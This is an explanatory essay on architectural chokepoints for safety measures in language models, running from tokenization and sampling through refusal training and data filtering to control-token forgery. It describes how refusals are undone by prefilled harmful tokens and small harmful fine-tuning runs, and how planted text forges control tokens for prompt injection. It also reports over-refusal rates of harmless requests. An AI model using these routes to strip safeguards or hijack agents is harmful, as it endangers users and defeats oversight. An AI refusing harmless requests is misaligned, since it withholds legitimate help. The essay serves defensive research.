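# Architectural chokepoints as places for safety interventions in language models

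## How text passes through a language model, and what makes a place in it a chokepoint

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, picks one, appends it and repeats. Companies that release these models add safety measures meant to keep them from helping with harms such as weapons or fraud, and they can put those measures in different places. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, spreads its effect across billions of numerical weights. Other measures sit at a narrow point that text has to pass through on its way in or out. That point might be the program that cuts text into pieces, the last vector the model computes, the matrix that turns this vector into scores, the procedure that picks the next piece, or a separate classifier that reads the result.

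A chokepoint is a narrow place in this path through which every output of a given kind must pass. Chokepoints are attractive for safety interventions because monitoring one narrow place is easier than monitoring many. Whether this works for language models depends on what passes through each chokepoint and who controls it.

### One request, step by step

Take *Llama 3.1 8B*, a model with about 8 billion weights that Meta released in July 2024. It is small and old by 2026 standards, but its dimensions are public and safety researchers still experiment on it. Suppose a user types, "Which household cleaners should never be mixed?"

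The text first reaches the tokenizer, a program that cuts it into pieces called tokens and replaces each piece with its number in a fixed list. The model works only with these numbers. Llama 3's list has about 128,000 entries, including 28,000 that Meta added to handle languages other than English. According to Meta's technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a token covers 3.94 characters of English on average, so a page of 2,000 characters becomes roughly 500 tokens. A chat service also inserts control tokens, which are reserved entries in the list that mark where the user's turn, the model's turn, or a tool's output begins.

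For each token number, the model looks up a vector of 4,096 numbers called the token's embedding. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector that the model keeps at each token position and updates at every layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and everything the earlier layers added.

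Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each containing attention and a small neural network that processes every position separately. Attention is the only operation that lets positions influence one another, as *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) points out. It compares a "query" vector from the current position with "key" vectors from that position and the earlier ones, converts the similarities into weights, and uses the weights to average a set of "value" vectors. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a tutorial, gives a toy example with the words "refund", "order" and "please". The vector at "please" ends up combining information from all three, which is why the last position alone is enough to predict what comes next.

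After layer 32 and a normalisation step, the vector at the last position is the final hidden state, h. The unembedding matrix W holds one row of 4,096 numbers for every token in the vocabulary, and the model multiplies the two:

z = W h

Each entry of z is a logit, the raw score of one token. It is the inner product of h with that token's row, so for rows of similar length, a token scores high when h points in roughly the same direction as its row. The matrix has about 524 million entries, around a fifteenth of the whole model. Anything the layers have computed about household cleaners can affect the next token only through the 4,096 numbers in h. *Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) builds a defence on this fact by anchoring the final hidden states of harmful queries to their original values while a customer fine-tunes the model.

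The softmax function then turns scores into probabilities. It exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so that the results add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can set. If only three tokens existed, with scores 5, 3 and 1, a temperature of 1 would give them probabilities of about 87, 12 and 2 percent. At a temperature of 0.5, the first token's probability would rise to about 98 percent. An exponential is never zero, so softmax gives every token some chance, however low its score.

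The sampler picks one token, either at random according to these probabilities or by a stricter rule, such as always taking the most likely one. It may also discard unlikely tokens before it draws. The model then takes the chosen token as new input and runs again, so a reply of 300 tokens takes 300 passes. The tokenizer uses its list to turn the token numbers back into text. If the model runs on a company's servers, an output filter may check the text before the user sees it. This filter is a classifier outside the model that can stop a reply, and some versions work while the text is still streaming.

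| Place | What passes there | Size in Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Residual stream | one vector per position, updated by 32 layers | 4,096 numbers |
| Final hidden state | one vector per new token | 4,096 numbers |
| Logits | one score for each token in the vocabulary | about 128,000 numbers |
| Sampler's choice | one token | one of about 128,000, or 17 bits |

The path narrows from 8 billion weights to 4,096 numbers, widens to 128,000 scores, and then narrows to a single choice.

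### What gets round the exit

The narrowing applies to the output tokens but not to all the information that passes between steps, because attention lets later positions read what the layers computed at earlier ones. *Beyond Speedup* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the software that runs the model stores the keys and values of every past token at every layer in a KV cache, and the model reads from this cache when it processes each new token.

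The size of this second route follows from Meta's published dimensions. Each of the 32 layers keeps eight key vectors and eight value vectors per position, each 128 numbers long, for a total of 65,536 numbers per token. This is sixteen times the size of the final hidden state. After a prompt of 1,000 tokens, about 65 million numbers are available to every later step, and none of them has gone through the final hidden state, the unembedding matrix or the sampler. No later position reads the final hidden state, which affects the rest of the reply only through the token it helps to select.

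A rule in the sampler can replace an unwanted token with a harmless one. The next step starts from the substitute, but it also reads the stored states of earlier positions, which the substitution doesn't change. If the middle layers had already assembled a harmful answer in those states, the model can return to it a few words later, so a check at the sampler has to run at every token. This is inconvenient but workable for controlling what text reaches a user, because all text passes through the sampler unless the service also gives out the raw scores, which leave the model before the sampler acts. The check is much less useful for monitoring what the model is computing but has not yet written.

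### Three questions from computer security

Security engineers faced a version of this problem when the US Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share one computer, and had to assume that some of them would write programs to take it over. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what the user may do. The study required that nobody be able to tamper with the mechanism, that the system always invoke it, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely.

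The study also showed how a real system failed to meet them. On one Honeywell machine, the hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write files, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement switched off. The operating system was too large to serve as the monitor itself, because it and its supporting software had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely.

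The second requirement is close to what Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder called complete mediation in 1975, the principle that a system should check every access to every object for authority. They applied it to start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal running, and they distrusted schemes that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. A chat service that screens only the opening message of a conversation would be such a scheme.

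The idea has returned with AI agents, programs in which a language model takes actions such as running commands. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which treats agents as a kind of operating system and tests three coding agents, concludes that a reference monitor cannot be part of the prompt. A safety rule in the prompt reaches the model in the same input as the untrusted material it should govern, and that material can override the rule however carefully a developer words it. On this account, the check must be outside the model, but moving it there is not enough. It must also cover every path, and a monitor that is itself a language model still reads text that the agent controls.

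For a language model, the old requirements become three questions about any place in the pipeline: does every output pass through it, can harm be recognised there, and who can remove it?

The first question is again whether mediation is complete, and the answer depends on the kind of output. Every token the model writes passes through the final hidden state. An output filter covers only the text that its operator routes through it, so it doesn't cover text from a copy of the model running elsewhere.

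Anderson hardly had to ask whether harm could be recognised at a given place, because the 1972 monitor looked up what was allowed in a matrix of users and files. Nobody has such a matrix for sentences. The reply about household cleaners may well begin with the token "Bleach", and so may instructions for poisoning somebody. The token is the same number in both cases, so the narrowest place on the path is a poor one for judging meaning, at least for a check that looks at one token at a time. The final hidden state carries far more information. In *HeadEdit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that, before the reply began, simple linear classifiers could extract information from this state about how the model was going to behave.

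Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to grant access by listing what is permitted, because a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through and may go unnoticed in normal use. Their warning applies to safety filters for language models, which mostly work by prohibition because nobody can list all permissible text.

The third question, who can remove the measure, restates the requirement that the mechanism be tamper proof, and the answer depends on the person. The requirement that the mechanism be small enough to test completely has no good counterpart. A sampler rule that bans certain tokens may take a few lines of code, all of which an engineer can check, but a classifier that judges whether a paragraph is dangerous is usually another neural network, and no one can test it on every paragraph. The comparison with the reference monitor is weakest here, because placing a check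 at a narrow point does not make the check itself simple.

### Four levels of access

The strength of a safety measure depends on what an attacker can access. Most people can choose only the prompt that enters the tokenizer and perhaps a few settings that the provider exposes. The weights, the sampler and any filter stay on the provider's machines. Their one advantage is that they can try repeatedly.

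Someone other than the user, who may never use the model, can plant text in a document that the model will read, such as a web page, an email or a file in a software project. The user is then usually the victim, and the harm tends to be an action, such as sending private data to a stranger, whereas a jailbreak by the user produces a forbidden answer. Control tokens matter here because they mark which words came from the user and which came from the document.

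A customer who fine-tunes a model through its provider can also influence the model's weights. Lu and colleagues study this case, in which the customer uploads training examples and the provider runs the training. In most of their experiments, the customer's data contained 1,000 examples, one in ten of them harmful. The provider controls the training procedure and can add a safety term to it. After training, the provider still runs the tokenizer, the sampler and any filter.

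The last person holds the weights. The licence for Llama 3.1 8B lets anyone who accepts it copy and modify the model, and the sample commands on the model's page let the user set the temperature. Meta's policy forbids uses such as fraud and weapons development, but this is a legal restraint and doesn't remove any capability from the model. Whoever runs the model can change the sampler, retrain the weights and leave out the output filter. Anderson excluded this situation from the start, because the reference monitor presupposed adequate physical protection of the computer. A developer can't provide that protection for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computer.

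### How experiments keep score

One of the two main measures researchers report for the strength of a defence is the harmful score, the percentage of responses that a moderation model labels harmful. Its accuracy depends on the accuracy of the moderation model. When Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the mixed data without any defence, the harmful score averaged 70.7 across four tasks. The same models averaged 78 percent on the legitimate tasks, so a provider looking only at task performance could easily have missed the damage.

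Attack success rate is the percentage of adversarial attempts that obtain the forbidden behaviour, so it depends on what the experimenters count as an attempt. If each try independently has a 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes a hundred tries has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The same defence can therefore have an attack success rate of 1 percent if each try counts as an attempt, or 63 percent if each set of a hundred tries does.

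Both numbers fall to zero for a model that refuses everything, so they mean little without a measure of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Over-refusal is likely to affect the question about cleaners, because it shares vocabulary with dangerous questions. He and colleagues measured both kinds of error together by mixing harmless requests that a model should answer with unsafe ones it should decline. Before any correction, the small model Qwen3-4B answered only 57.3 percent of the harmless requests, while Llama 3.2 3B answered 90.8 percent. Their tests on unnecessary tool use also show that measuring only one kind of error can mislead. One earlier method cut a Llama model's needless tool calls from 100 to 5.8 percent, but correct decisions about when to use a tool also fell, from 63.2 to 41.1 percent.

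Benchmark accuracy, usually on mathematics or science questions, shows whether a safety measure has damaged unrelated abilities. Safety measures also add compute, and it matters whether they add it once or on every request. The anchoring method of Lu and colleagues raised training compute to 1.07 times the usual amount in its standard form and up to 1.39 times with more anchors, but the provider trains each customer's model this way only once. A classifier that reads every reply adds compute to every request.

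## Safety training and data filtering, spread across the weights

Developers pay for refusal training once, and its effect stays in the weights, so it adds nothing to the cost of each request. Training starts from a base model, which has learned only to continue text and will often continue a harmful request with a helpful answer. Developers fine-tune this model to imitate example replies, some of which are refusals. They also have it generate replies and reward those that get high scores from a model trained on human ratings. A variant called direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on pairs of better and worse replies, without a scoring model.

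Imitation works by lowering a loss, which is large when the model finds the example reply y unlikely given the request x:

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Suppose a training example contains a request for help with money laundering and a reply that begins "I cannot". Training calculates how slightly increasing each weight would change the loss, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The calculation runs backwards from the token scores through every layer, so a single refusal adjusts weights at all depths. By the end of training, the chat model differs from the base model by billions of small changes, and nothing marks which of them produce refusals.

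Refusal training is spread across the weights, so it lacks the small, completely testable part that Anderson wanted. A developer has to ask the finished model dangerous questions and count the refusals. Its coverage is good because every output depends on the weights, and the network can use the whole conversation to recognise harm. But anyone who can train the model further can remove the refusal behaviour.

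### Refusals that depend on the first few words

The changes reach the whole network, but they affect some parts of a reply much more than others. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the base and chat versions of two open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. They took 330 harmful instructions, attached a harmful answer to each, and asked at every position how differently the two versions predicted the next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree:

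D = Σᵥ p_chat(v) · log( p_chat(v) / p_base(v) )

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The divergence was high over the first few tokens and much lower after that. Once a harmful answer had started, the chat model continued it much as the base model would have.

The first words of a reply strongly affect whether the rest is harmful. Llama-2's chat version began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1 percent of its replies to the harmful instructions. Its base version, which had no refusal training, gave harmful answers 68.6 percent of the time, but only 2.1 percent when the experimenters started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". The same words cut the base Gemma model's rate from 85.4 to 1.0 percent. The base models had already learned from ordinary text that an apology is seldom followed by the thing apologised for.

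Safety training can make a harmful answer unlikely by changing little more than the probability of its first token. The probability of the answer is the probability of that token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. If training lowers the first factor to 0.001, the product is only 0.0009 even when the second factor is still 0.9. Little in the training lowers the second factor. People who write example replies don't normally start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway. When the model learns from its own replies, it soon stops opening with harmful words, so it is rarely penalised for what would have followed. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes this concentration on the first tokens to token-by-token generation itself, in which each token has to fit the text before it.

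Qi and colleagues then had Llama-2's chat version continue replies that already began with tokens of a harmful answer. It produced harmful content in 42.1 percent of cases when given five tokens and 57.0 percent when given forty.

They also tried to make the refusal deeper. They wrote 256 training examples in which the reply begins a harmful answer, continues for up to 100 tokens, and then switches to a refusal. They mixed these with ordinary instructions. The 42.1 percent fell to 2.8 percent and the 57.0 percent to 4.5 percent. The model lost little general quality, winning 49.5 percent of comparisons against a reference model instead of 51.8 percent. Against prompts that an algorithm had optimised to break the model, the drop was smaller, from 36.5 to 18.4 percent, and the model was still vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples.

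Later training methods reach further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains in stages and compares the result with standard DPO. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, its measure of how strongly a model suppresses unsafe tokens rose from 3.3 to 9.0, averaged over three models. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model write an assessment of the conversation before it decides whether to answer. Training then affects the whole assessment, most strongly near the decision, but the effect fades afterwards, so the text that follows a wrong decision probably gets little protection. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) instead restores the refusal during generation.

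### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. Several studies find that these models lose the refusal at one particular point, but the studies disagree about which point.

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) finds that partly aligned reasoning models' tendency to refuse persists early in the reasoning but drops sharply on the fixed tokens that close the thinking section. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) also describes this late drop and notes that many of the models had correctly identified the prompt as harmful.

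Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, place the drop at the first generated token. They paired reasoning models built on Llama and Qwen with ordinary chat models from the same families, and derived from the chat models a set of directions in the residual stream associated with refusal. They then measured, token by token, how far each model's internal vectors pointed in those directions. The models in each pair stayed fairly close while reading a harmful prompt, but at the first generated token the chat model's signal stayed strong and the reasoning model's collapsed. On a normalised scale, the gap between the models widened by 189 percent in the Llama pair but only by 20 percent in the smaller Qwen pair.

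Most of the reasoning models' replies opened with a word like "Okay" or "Alright", even when they ended in a refusal. When Yang and colleagues forced the replies to open with a safety-related word instead, the attack success rate on a set of harmful questions fell from 37.4 to 4.5 percent for the 8-billion-weight Llama model and from 49.2 to 20.1 percent for the 7-billion-weight Qwen model. They then trained an artificial token (4,096 numbers for the Llama model) to use in the same position, which cut the Llama model's rate to 2.2 percent. Over-refusal rose from 5.2 to 11.6 percent in the Llama model and from 13.2 to 37.2 percent in the Qwen model. Optimised attack prompts still succeeded against the Llama model a quarter of the time.

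The studies used different models and measured refusal differently, so they don't settle whether the beginning or the end of the reasoning matters more. Either way, a disposition that training instilled by changing billions of weights can depend on a few positions in the text.

### Why a little further training undoes it

Harmful fine-tuning, which is further training on data that includes harmful examples, quickly removes a model's refusals. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2's chat version on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate rose from 1.5 percent to 22.4 percent after two updates of the weights, 76.4 percent after four and 87.9 percent after six. The loss was highest on the first few tokens of each example, because refusal training had made those tokens unlikely, so the updates changed their probabilities most.

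Harmless data can have a similar but milder effect. Training on a dataset of dialogue summaries raised Llama-2's rate from 1.5 to 23.4 percent but barely changed Gemma's.

If the damage happens mostly at the start of the reply, a provider could protect the start. Qi and colleagues changed the fine-tuning loss to keep the probabilities of the first five tokens close to the aligned model's. After training on the 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate was 4.6 percent instead of 88.9. The loss of accuracy depended on the customer's task. Llama-2 scored 37.4 percent on school mathematics problems, against 41.7 without the constraint, while Gemma's score did not fall. In longer training on mixed data, Lu and colleagues found this defence held up better than three others they tried, but the harmful score still reached about 25.

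The other three, Lisa, Vaccine and Booster, each constrain a property inside the model rather than its output. Lu and colleagues describe each as relying on the assumption that any loss of safety must show up in that property. They tested these assumptions one at a time on Llama 3.1 8B.

Lisa limits how far the weights move from their aligned values during a customer's training, on the assumption that refusals disappear only after the weights have moved far. To test this assumption, Lu and colleagues trained a model on 500 harmful examples with a penalty on distance. Between steps 60 and 600, the distance fell from 0.90 to 0.88 while the harmful score rose from 8 to 73. They also trained without the penalty on 500 film-review sentences, a harmless task, and the weights moved by more than 2, so a provider who used distance as an alarm would have stopped the harmless training before the harmful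 training.

Limiting the distance from the aligned model fails here because distance is a single number computed from a huge number of weights. The weight settings at a distance of 0.9 form the surface of a sphere with almost as many dimensions as there are trainable weights. Training can move along that surface, without increasing the distance, until it reaches a region where the model complies. Some limit must be tight enough to prevent this, since a limit of zero would allow no change, but it would probably also stop customers from teaching the model anything.

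Vaccine assumes that safety fails when the vectors that the layers compute drift too far from those of the aligned model. It simulates this drift during alignment so that the model learns to keep refusing despite it. Lu and colleagues tested the assumption by penalising drift at every layer during harmful training. Drift stayed close to 35 between steps 120 and 480, while the harmful score rose from 12 to 59. This drift measure is an average over all layers and directions, so it doesn't show whether the vectors moved in the few directions that determine whether the model refuses or complies.

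Booster also acts during alignment. It adds a penalty aimed at the directions in which harmful examples would push the weights, so that later training makes less progress along them. This can work only if such directions are few enough to cover. Lu and colleagues drew a direction at random for each weight matrix and allowed training to change the matrix only in this form:

ΔW = B Aᵀ

A is the random direction, which stays fixed while training adjusts only B. The change to the matrix therefore depends on just one random feature of the layer's input. The harmful score passed 65 with each of eight different draws of A. The eight changes were almost exactly perpendicular to one another, so a defence that blocked one would have done nothing about the other seven.

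The restriction still leaves thousands of adjustable numbers per matrix, because B has one entry for each of the matrix's outputs. Random directions in a space this large are nearly always perpendicular. But eight successes out of eight are hard to explain if harmful directions are rare.

Lu and colleagues attribute these failures to a common cause, redundancy. A model has far more weights than it needs for any one behaviour, so many different settings of the weights produce the same harmful reply, and a constraint that excludes some of them leaves others that training can still reach. The researchers tested general versions of each constraint on one model, but the published defences did no better in long training, where harmful scores rose above 30 within ten passes through the data. They therefore moved their own constraint to the final hidden state.

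### Protecting the parts that refuse

A more selective defence would find the components that produce refusals and protect only those. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-9B on ten harmful examples, after which attacks succeeded between 67 and 75 percent of the time. Earlier work had found that refusal corresponds to a small set of directions in the residual stream. During the harmful fine-tuning, the vectors for dangerous prompts moved away from these directions, and the directions themselves rotated.

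RefusalGuard leaves the original weights alone and trains small add-on modules that edit the vectors at chosen layers. It adds a penalty to the loss for the customer's task:

L = L_task + λ · average of ‖P (h′ − h)‖²

Here h is a vector before the edit and h′ is the same vector after it. P keeps only the part of the change that lies along the refusal directions, so changes in any other direction are unrestricted. After the same ten harmful examples, attacks succeeded no more than 3 percent of the time on either model. A separate rating of the replies' harmfulness fell less steeply, from 3.78 to 1.85 for Llama on one set of prompts.

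RefusalGuard led to lower scores on school mathematics than ordinary fine-tuning did, 67 percent against 76 for Llama and 60 against 71 for Gemma. Ten examples are also a much weaker test than the 500 that Lu and colleagues used, and redundancy gives some reason to expect that longer training would get around the penalty. The penalty protects only hosted models whose provider runs the training, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can train without it.

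Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, strengthen such components by editing the weights, without training. They searched for the components using pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as a request for instructions to make a bomb and one for instructions to make a model. Each attention layer contains several heads, which separately draw information from earlier text. Some heads, mostly in the early and middle layers, attended to the dangerous word, and the paper calls these harmful detection heads. Other heads (refusal heads) and some individual neurons (safety neurons) pushed the residual stream towards refusal while the language model was replying. Disabling the detection heads or the safety neurons weakened the output of the refusal heads, while disabling the same number of random components hardly weakened it.

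Refusal training leaves several identifiable parts in a model, and their arrangement varies between models. In five of the six models Chu and colleagues studied, copying the detection heads' output from a harmless prompt into a harmful one removed between a fifth and a third of the refusal signal. In Llama 3 it removed less than 1 percent, which suggests the signal takes more routes in that model.

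The defence multiplies the output weights of the top 3 percent of detection and refusal heads by 2 and, in some models, those of the top 1 percent of safety neurons by 1.5. Chu and colleagues then generated new attack prompts targeting the edited models. The share of safe replies rose from 43 to about 70 percent on average, but the gains varied widely between models. Llama 3 went from 77 to 98 percent, while Guanaco, which had weak refusals to begin with, went only from 10 to 18 percent.

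Accuracy on four standard benchmarks fell by 1.7 points on average, but some losses were larger. Qwen2.5's accuracy on questions about everyday physical situations dropped from 79.2 to 71.6 percent. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by more than half in Llama 2, from 11.6 to 18.4, though Chu and colleagues describe the perplexity increases as modest. Over-refusal went up in five of the six models. Mistral refused 48.3 percent of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, up from 31.6 percent.

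Strengthening more parts of a model does not always make it safer. In Llama 3, doubling both kinds of attention head raised the share of safe replies under the strongest attack to 89 percent, but adding the safety neurons to the edit lowered it back to 27 percent. Chu and colleagues did not study whether the edit survives later fine-tuning.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Refusal training and the defences built around it affect whether a model will use dangerous knowledge, but they leave that knowledge in the weights. This helps to explain why six updates can be enough to undo a refusal, since the attacker doesn't have to teach the model anything new. A developer can avoid this by filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data.

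In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested data filtering on biology relevant to weapons. They trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The first stage of their filter passes every document that contains fewer than two terms from a list of suspicious keywords, which clears more than 90 percent of the collection with very little computation. The second stage uses a small neural classifier to select which of the remaining documents to remove. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computation as training.

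In practice they erred on the side of removing too much. For the main training phase, they dropped every document the keyword list flagged, 8.4 percent of the total, without using the classifier to check them. They used the classifier only in a shorter final phase, and only for some models. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so filtering did not reduce the amount of training text.

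The filtered models scored close to chance on questions about the removed topics when they judged each answer separately. They did somewhat better on multiple-choice questions, which are easier to guess. Always picking the longest answer gets 46 percent of the questions right on the original version of the test. O'Brien and colleagues saw no overall loss across general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

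They then tried to train the knowledge back in, using 305 million tokens of biology papers over 10,000 steps. The filtered models remained resistant throughout, whereas earlier safeguards, all added after the main training, had failed within a few hundred steps. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly disabled circuit breaking, an alternative method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics.

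Filtering training data doesn't stop a model from using information in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer before the question, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one. This matters for any model that can search the web, although a person with the same search tool could often find the passage without the model's help. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the supplied passage, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination held up against both harmful fine-tuning and a supplied passage at once.

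Filtering also seems to remove knowledge but not dispositions. Other groups had removed toxic text from training data and found that their models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a few documents, which a filter can find, whereas a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help with a crime from almost any text. If they are right, filtering can't replace refusal training, because some harmful requests, such as writing a fraudulent email, don't require rare facts.

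Removing whole documents also removes the harmless text in them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead, using medicine as a safe stand-in for a dangerous subject. This reduced medical ability as much as removing documents did, with less harm to other abilities. The method worked better on larger models, and the largest needed 7,000 times as much compute to learn medicine. The models could still learn how to respond to medical questions, so a developer can filter out a subject and also train the model to refuse to discuss it.

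### Removing what a model has already learned

Filtering requires a developer to decide before training what the model should not know, and retraining is expensive. Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge from a finished model. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that most of these methods do not achieve unlearning, a term they would reserve for a strict guarantee: after unlearning a set of documents F from a collection D, the model should be practically indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on D without F. Many published methods only make the model fail to produce certain answers, which researchers then count as forgetting. A little more fine-tuning can bring the answers back. So can quantization, which is not an attack but a way to save memory by storing the weights with fewer digits.

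The usual baseline in this research is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which trains a finished model so that text on the target subject produces meaningless internal vectors. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) compares RMU with a method that prepares for removal during training. The method reserves a small set of attention heads and neurons for the unwanted subject. When a training document is about that subject, the method sets the updates for all other weights to zero, so that only the reserved weights learn from it. When a document is clearly about something else, the method switches the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them. Setting the reserved weights to zero after training then removes most of the model's knowledge of the subject.

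Reserving weights for a hazardous subject puts knowledge that is normally distributed across the network in a single place, where a developer can find it and delete it. It also copes better than filtering with labelling mistakes, which are common. Shilov and colleagues note that when the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98 percent of the hazardous documents, only about 44 percent of the documents it flags are hazardous. If a filter misses a document, the whole network learns from it. With reserved weights, an unlabelled document on the subject mostly updates the reserved part, because the model already handles the subject there.

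A test of this method, called selective gradient masking, removed biology from a model of 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. The model then needed 92 million tokens of biology training to match an ordinary model, compared with 13 million after RMU. Plain data filtering did about as well, at 85 million tokens, or 92 million when the filter also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. Selective gradient masking therefore resists retraining about as long as filtering does, but it preserves more neighbouring knowledge. It slowed general learning by 6 percent.

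In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data, then used a sample of it for reversed training. Every 50 steps, they took one step in the opposite direction, making the model worse at predicting the sampled documents. This kind of training tends to damage general ability when applied to a finished model, but it did little harm when spread through the whole of training. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did.

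| Millions of medical tokens needed | 113M weights | 224M weights | 521M weights | 1,030M weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Filtering with suppression during training | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, relearning took 20 times as much training with suppression as with filtering alone, and suppression's advantage grew with model size. RMU added almost nothing to filtering at any size. Performance on biology, the subject closest to medicine that Glarou and Jaggi wanted to keep, fell a little more than with filtering alone, but far less than performance on medicine.

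The absolute numbers are small, however. Two million tokens is a few hundred papers, and a filtered model in this experiment withstood about 100,000 tokens of training, whereas those of O'Brien and colleagues withstood 305 million. Much of the difference probably comes from how each study defined success. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning how they are written, well before it can answer hard questions about their contents. Glarou and Jaggi also chose the training settings that broke each model fastest. Their tests on medical questions support the results in the table, but less strongly. By the end of the longest attack, the suppressed model was still worse at medicine than the filtered model but no worse than the one with token filtering.

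These methods therefore increase the resources an attacker needs to get dangerous knowledge from an open-weight model. O'Brien and colleagues doubt that computing time is the main obstacle, since their longest attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors and anyone able to run 100 training steps can run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to get. The biology collection they used for their attacks is a fairly harmless substitute for what an attacker would need, yet it belongs to a set of research materials that cost more than $200,000 to produce.

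## The tokenizer

The tokenizer processes every message before the model does. It is poorly suited to detecting harm because it works on strings of characters without access to their meaning, but it can do two safety jobs that require no judgement about harm. The first is to keep control tokens, which mark turns, roles and tool results, separate from untrusted text. This separation matters most for defending against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a document that the model will read. The second is to ensure that the same text always reaches the model as the same sequence of numbers.

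### How ordinary text becomes a control token

Early payphones had a similar weakness. When a caller hung up, the phone sent a 2600 Hz tone over the line that carried the voice. A toy whistle from a cereal box produced the same tone, so callers could blow it into the handset and call for free. In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) use this story to present prompt injection as one of many flaws that arise when commands and data share a channel. Telephone companies solved the problem by putting signals and voice on separate channels, and database programmers solved a later version of it by passing the command and the user's data as separate arguments.

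A language model receives a single sequence of token numbers, so the separation depends on the control tokens. The software that prepares a prompt inserts the messages into a template, where strings of characters stand for the control tokens, and sends the whole text to the tokenizer. Before splitting the text into ordinary tokens, the tokenizer replaces each string listed in a special table with its reserved number. It has no record of which characters came from the template and which came from a message, so if a web page contains the string that opens a system turn, the model receives the same number as if the service had opened one. For open-weight models, these strings are public.

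*Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) examined how common the problem is. The researchers started with the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub and kept the 256 that had a chat template, a control token to test and a tokenizer that loaded without running the publisher's own code. In all 256, text in a user's message could produce a control token.

The usual advice is to turn on a setting that makes the tokenizer treat special tokens in the text as ordinary characters. With the setting on, 56.6 percent of the tokenizers were still forgeable. The setting covers only tokens that the publisher has labelled as special, and many publishers don't label the markers for tool calls, tool results and reasoning, which AI agents depend on. The setting failed on 84.7 percent of the 59 Qwen tokenizers, but on none of the 16 from Meta, Google and OpenAI.

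### Control tokens without names

Nameless tokenization removes the strings that stand for control tokens, so no text maps to those tokens, but each keeps its ID and embedding. The software copies the tokenizer for use on message content and empties the copy's table of special strings. The copy still splits ordinary text into tokens as before. Where a control token belongs in the template, the software writes its ID directly into the sequence, and it uses the copy to tokenize all the text in between.

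If C is the set of control tokens and E(t) is the set of tokens that the copy produces from a text t, the method guarantees that

E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every t

The guarantee holds because the program has no way to turn a string into a number in C, so it doesn't depend on a list of forbidden strings or on recognising an attack. An engineer can confirm this by reading a small amount of code. Few safety measures for language models come so close to Anderson's requirement that a mechanism be small enough to analyse completely. Yang, Jang and Lim also tried 16,415 altered versions of the control strings, with changes to case, spacing and character encoding. Ordinary tokenizers turned 27.3 percent of them into control tokens, or 5.1 percent with the recommended setting, while nameless tokenization turned none of them into control tokens.

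Filters that delete or alter the control strings also stopped all the variants, but they damage the text. A programmer might well want a model to read a log that contains the model's control strings. To measure the damage, Yang, Jang and Lim wrote 200 tasks in which the model had to copy, identify, count or redact such strings. Models with ordinary tokenization got 8.5 percent right, partly because a model that copies a control string emits the real token and ends its reply. Deleting the strings lowered the score to 2.2 percent, and replacing them with placeholders or similar-looking characters raised it to only 23 or 24 percent. Nameless tokenization raised it to 59.9 percent.

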